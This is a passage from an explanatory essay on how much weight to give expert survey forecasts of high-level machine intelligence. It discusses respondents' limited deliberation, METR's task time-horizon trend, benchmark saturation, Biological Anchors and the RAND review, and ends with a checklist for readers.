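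In 2016, 6% of respondents said they had thought "very little" about when HLMI would arrive, and 27% said "a little". In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked a similar question about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. It illustrated "very little" with "I can't remember thinking about this" and "a little" with "It has come up in conversation a few times". If the 2016 respondents understood the words in the same way, about a third of them had talked about the subject a few times at most before giving their three estimates.

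Researchers who have never worked out a date may still give useful answers, because they can know a good deal about which problems are hard and how quickly their own field has moved. But they have to turn that knowledge into a forecast during a 12-minute questionnaire that also covers several other subjects.

Comparing respondents who had thought about the subject with those who hadn't could show whether a lack of thought affects the answers. In 2023, those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median risk of extinction or severe disempowerment of 9%, while those who had thought little gave 5%, according to Grace and colleagues. The 2023 answers are public, so anyone could make the same comparison for dates. If the two groups gave similar dates, the lack of thought would add noise but no obvious bias. Much earlier dates from the thoughtful group would be harder to interpret, because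 people who expect HLMI soon also have more reason to think about it.

The respondents also seem not to have known what their colleagues believed. In 2016 a majority told AI Impacts that they disagreed "not much" with the typical researcher. That could be true in a relative sense, since half of any group is closer to the middle than the other half, but even people near the middle could be decades apart. In 2023, 44% said "not much", while 46% thought they disagreed a moderate amount and 10% a lot.

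Researchers who don't realize they disagree about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive have probably not argued about it much. Their average date summarizes private guesses that mostly went unchallenged, whereas climate scientists' estimates of warming follow decades of published criticism of each other's models. Calling the average a "consensus" overstates how well it has been tested.

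### What the dates leave out

It is hard to update a forecast date without knowing the reasoning behind it. Suppose two researchers both give HLMI a 50% chance by 2047. One thinks larger versions of today's designs will be enough but robots will take 20 years to catch up. The other thinks today's designs will reach a limit and someone will need 20 years to invent a replacement. The survey records the same answer for both, although a breakthrough in robotics should make the first researcher's date much earlier and barely affect the second's. The team asked some respondents why they disagreed with their colleagues, but the published dates come without such explanations.

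Survey answers can also be old by the time they are published, as the 2024 answers were. Groups that track measured trends can publish much faster, and their forecasts follow a stated rule that anyone can check.

METR's time horizon is the best-known example. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI system completes half the time. The RAND review reports that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 and had reached nearly five hours by December 2025. To reach a 40-hour working week at that pace would take

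7 months × log₂(40 / 5) = 21 months

or until about September 2027. If the doubling time were four months, it would take only a year.

The rule is clear but can be wrong. The seven-month trend would have reached 16 hours near the end of 2026. By May of that year, METR had already reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos, and had warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer. Many other tests have the same problem. The best scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024, close to the level of human experts. After that, the test could no longer distinguish well between the leading models.

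The trend doesn't give a date for HLMI either. METR's measure mainly covers software work, and nobody knows what horizon, if any, would mean that machines could do every task, including surgery and plumbing. Getting a date from the trend requires judging how far machines that can do software work are from machines that can do everything, which is the kind of expert guess the trend was supposed to replace.

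More elaborate models have this difficulty too. Biological Anchors, which Ajeya Cotra developed in 2020, estimates how much computation the human brain performs and projects when companies will be able to afford to train AI systems on a comparable scale. It originally gave a median date of about 2050. The RAND review says that analysts who put newer trends into such models get dates around 2030. The dates from other models differ even more than the answers to the survey's two questions. Grace and colleagues list medians from 2052 to after the year 3000. A model's advantage over a survey answer such as "40 years" is that a critic can find the assumption she rejects, change it and see what happens to the date.

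The RAND review argues that the general shift to earlier dates is more convincing because it appears independently in surveys, prediction markets and forecasting models. But these sources are not entirely independent. Survey respondents, people who bet on AI and people who build forecasting models all see the same product launches, so an impressive new system could make all of them expect AGI sooner, even if it revealed little about how far away AGI is. The shared shift is still evidence, but it is weaker evidence than three independent shifts would be.

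Grace argues that governments can't avoid guessing about timing, in reply to some critics who say researchers shouldn't guess at all when they have no good model. A decision to hurry a technology or to regulate it already depends on someone's view of what will happen, and the stated guesses of many well-informed people are often better than one official's unstated guess. This is a good reason to ask researchers, but it doesn't make any particular date reliable. Grace herself calls the forecasts rough estimates and says that people should often respond with more careful study rather than act on the exact numbers.

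### Checks before relying on a date

A reader who comes across a date from one of these surveys can avoid most mistakes by asking a few questions:

- What did the question actually say? Summaries often get this wrong. Language models wrote most of the first draft of the RAND review, and its human authors checked every citation, but it still gives HLMI the older definition about "most human professions". It also says that full automation of labor requires economic deployment, when respondents had instructions to ignore adoption.
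- When did people answer, as opposed to when the results came out?
- How many people answered this particular question, rather than the survey as a whole?
- Whom did the team invite, how many replied, and did anyone compare them with those who didn't?
- What are the early and late dates, as well as the 50% date?
- Did the same survey produce a very different date with different wording?
- What has happened since, on measures that someone updates regularly?
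- Would the decision change if the date were 20 years too early or too late? A hospital buying scanners that will last ten years can mostly ignore the difference between 2042 and 2062. A government deciding when to start safety work that will take 20 years can't.
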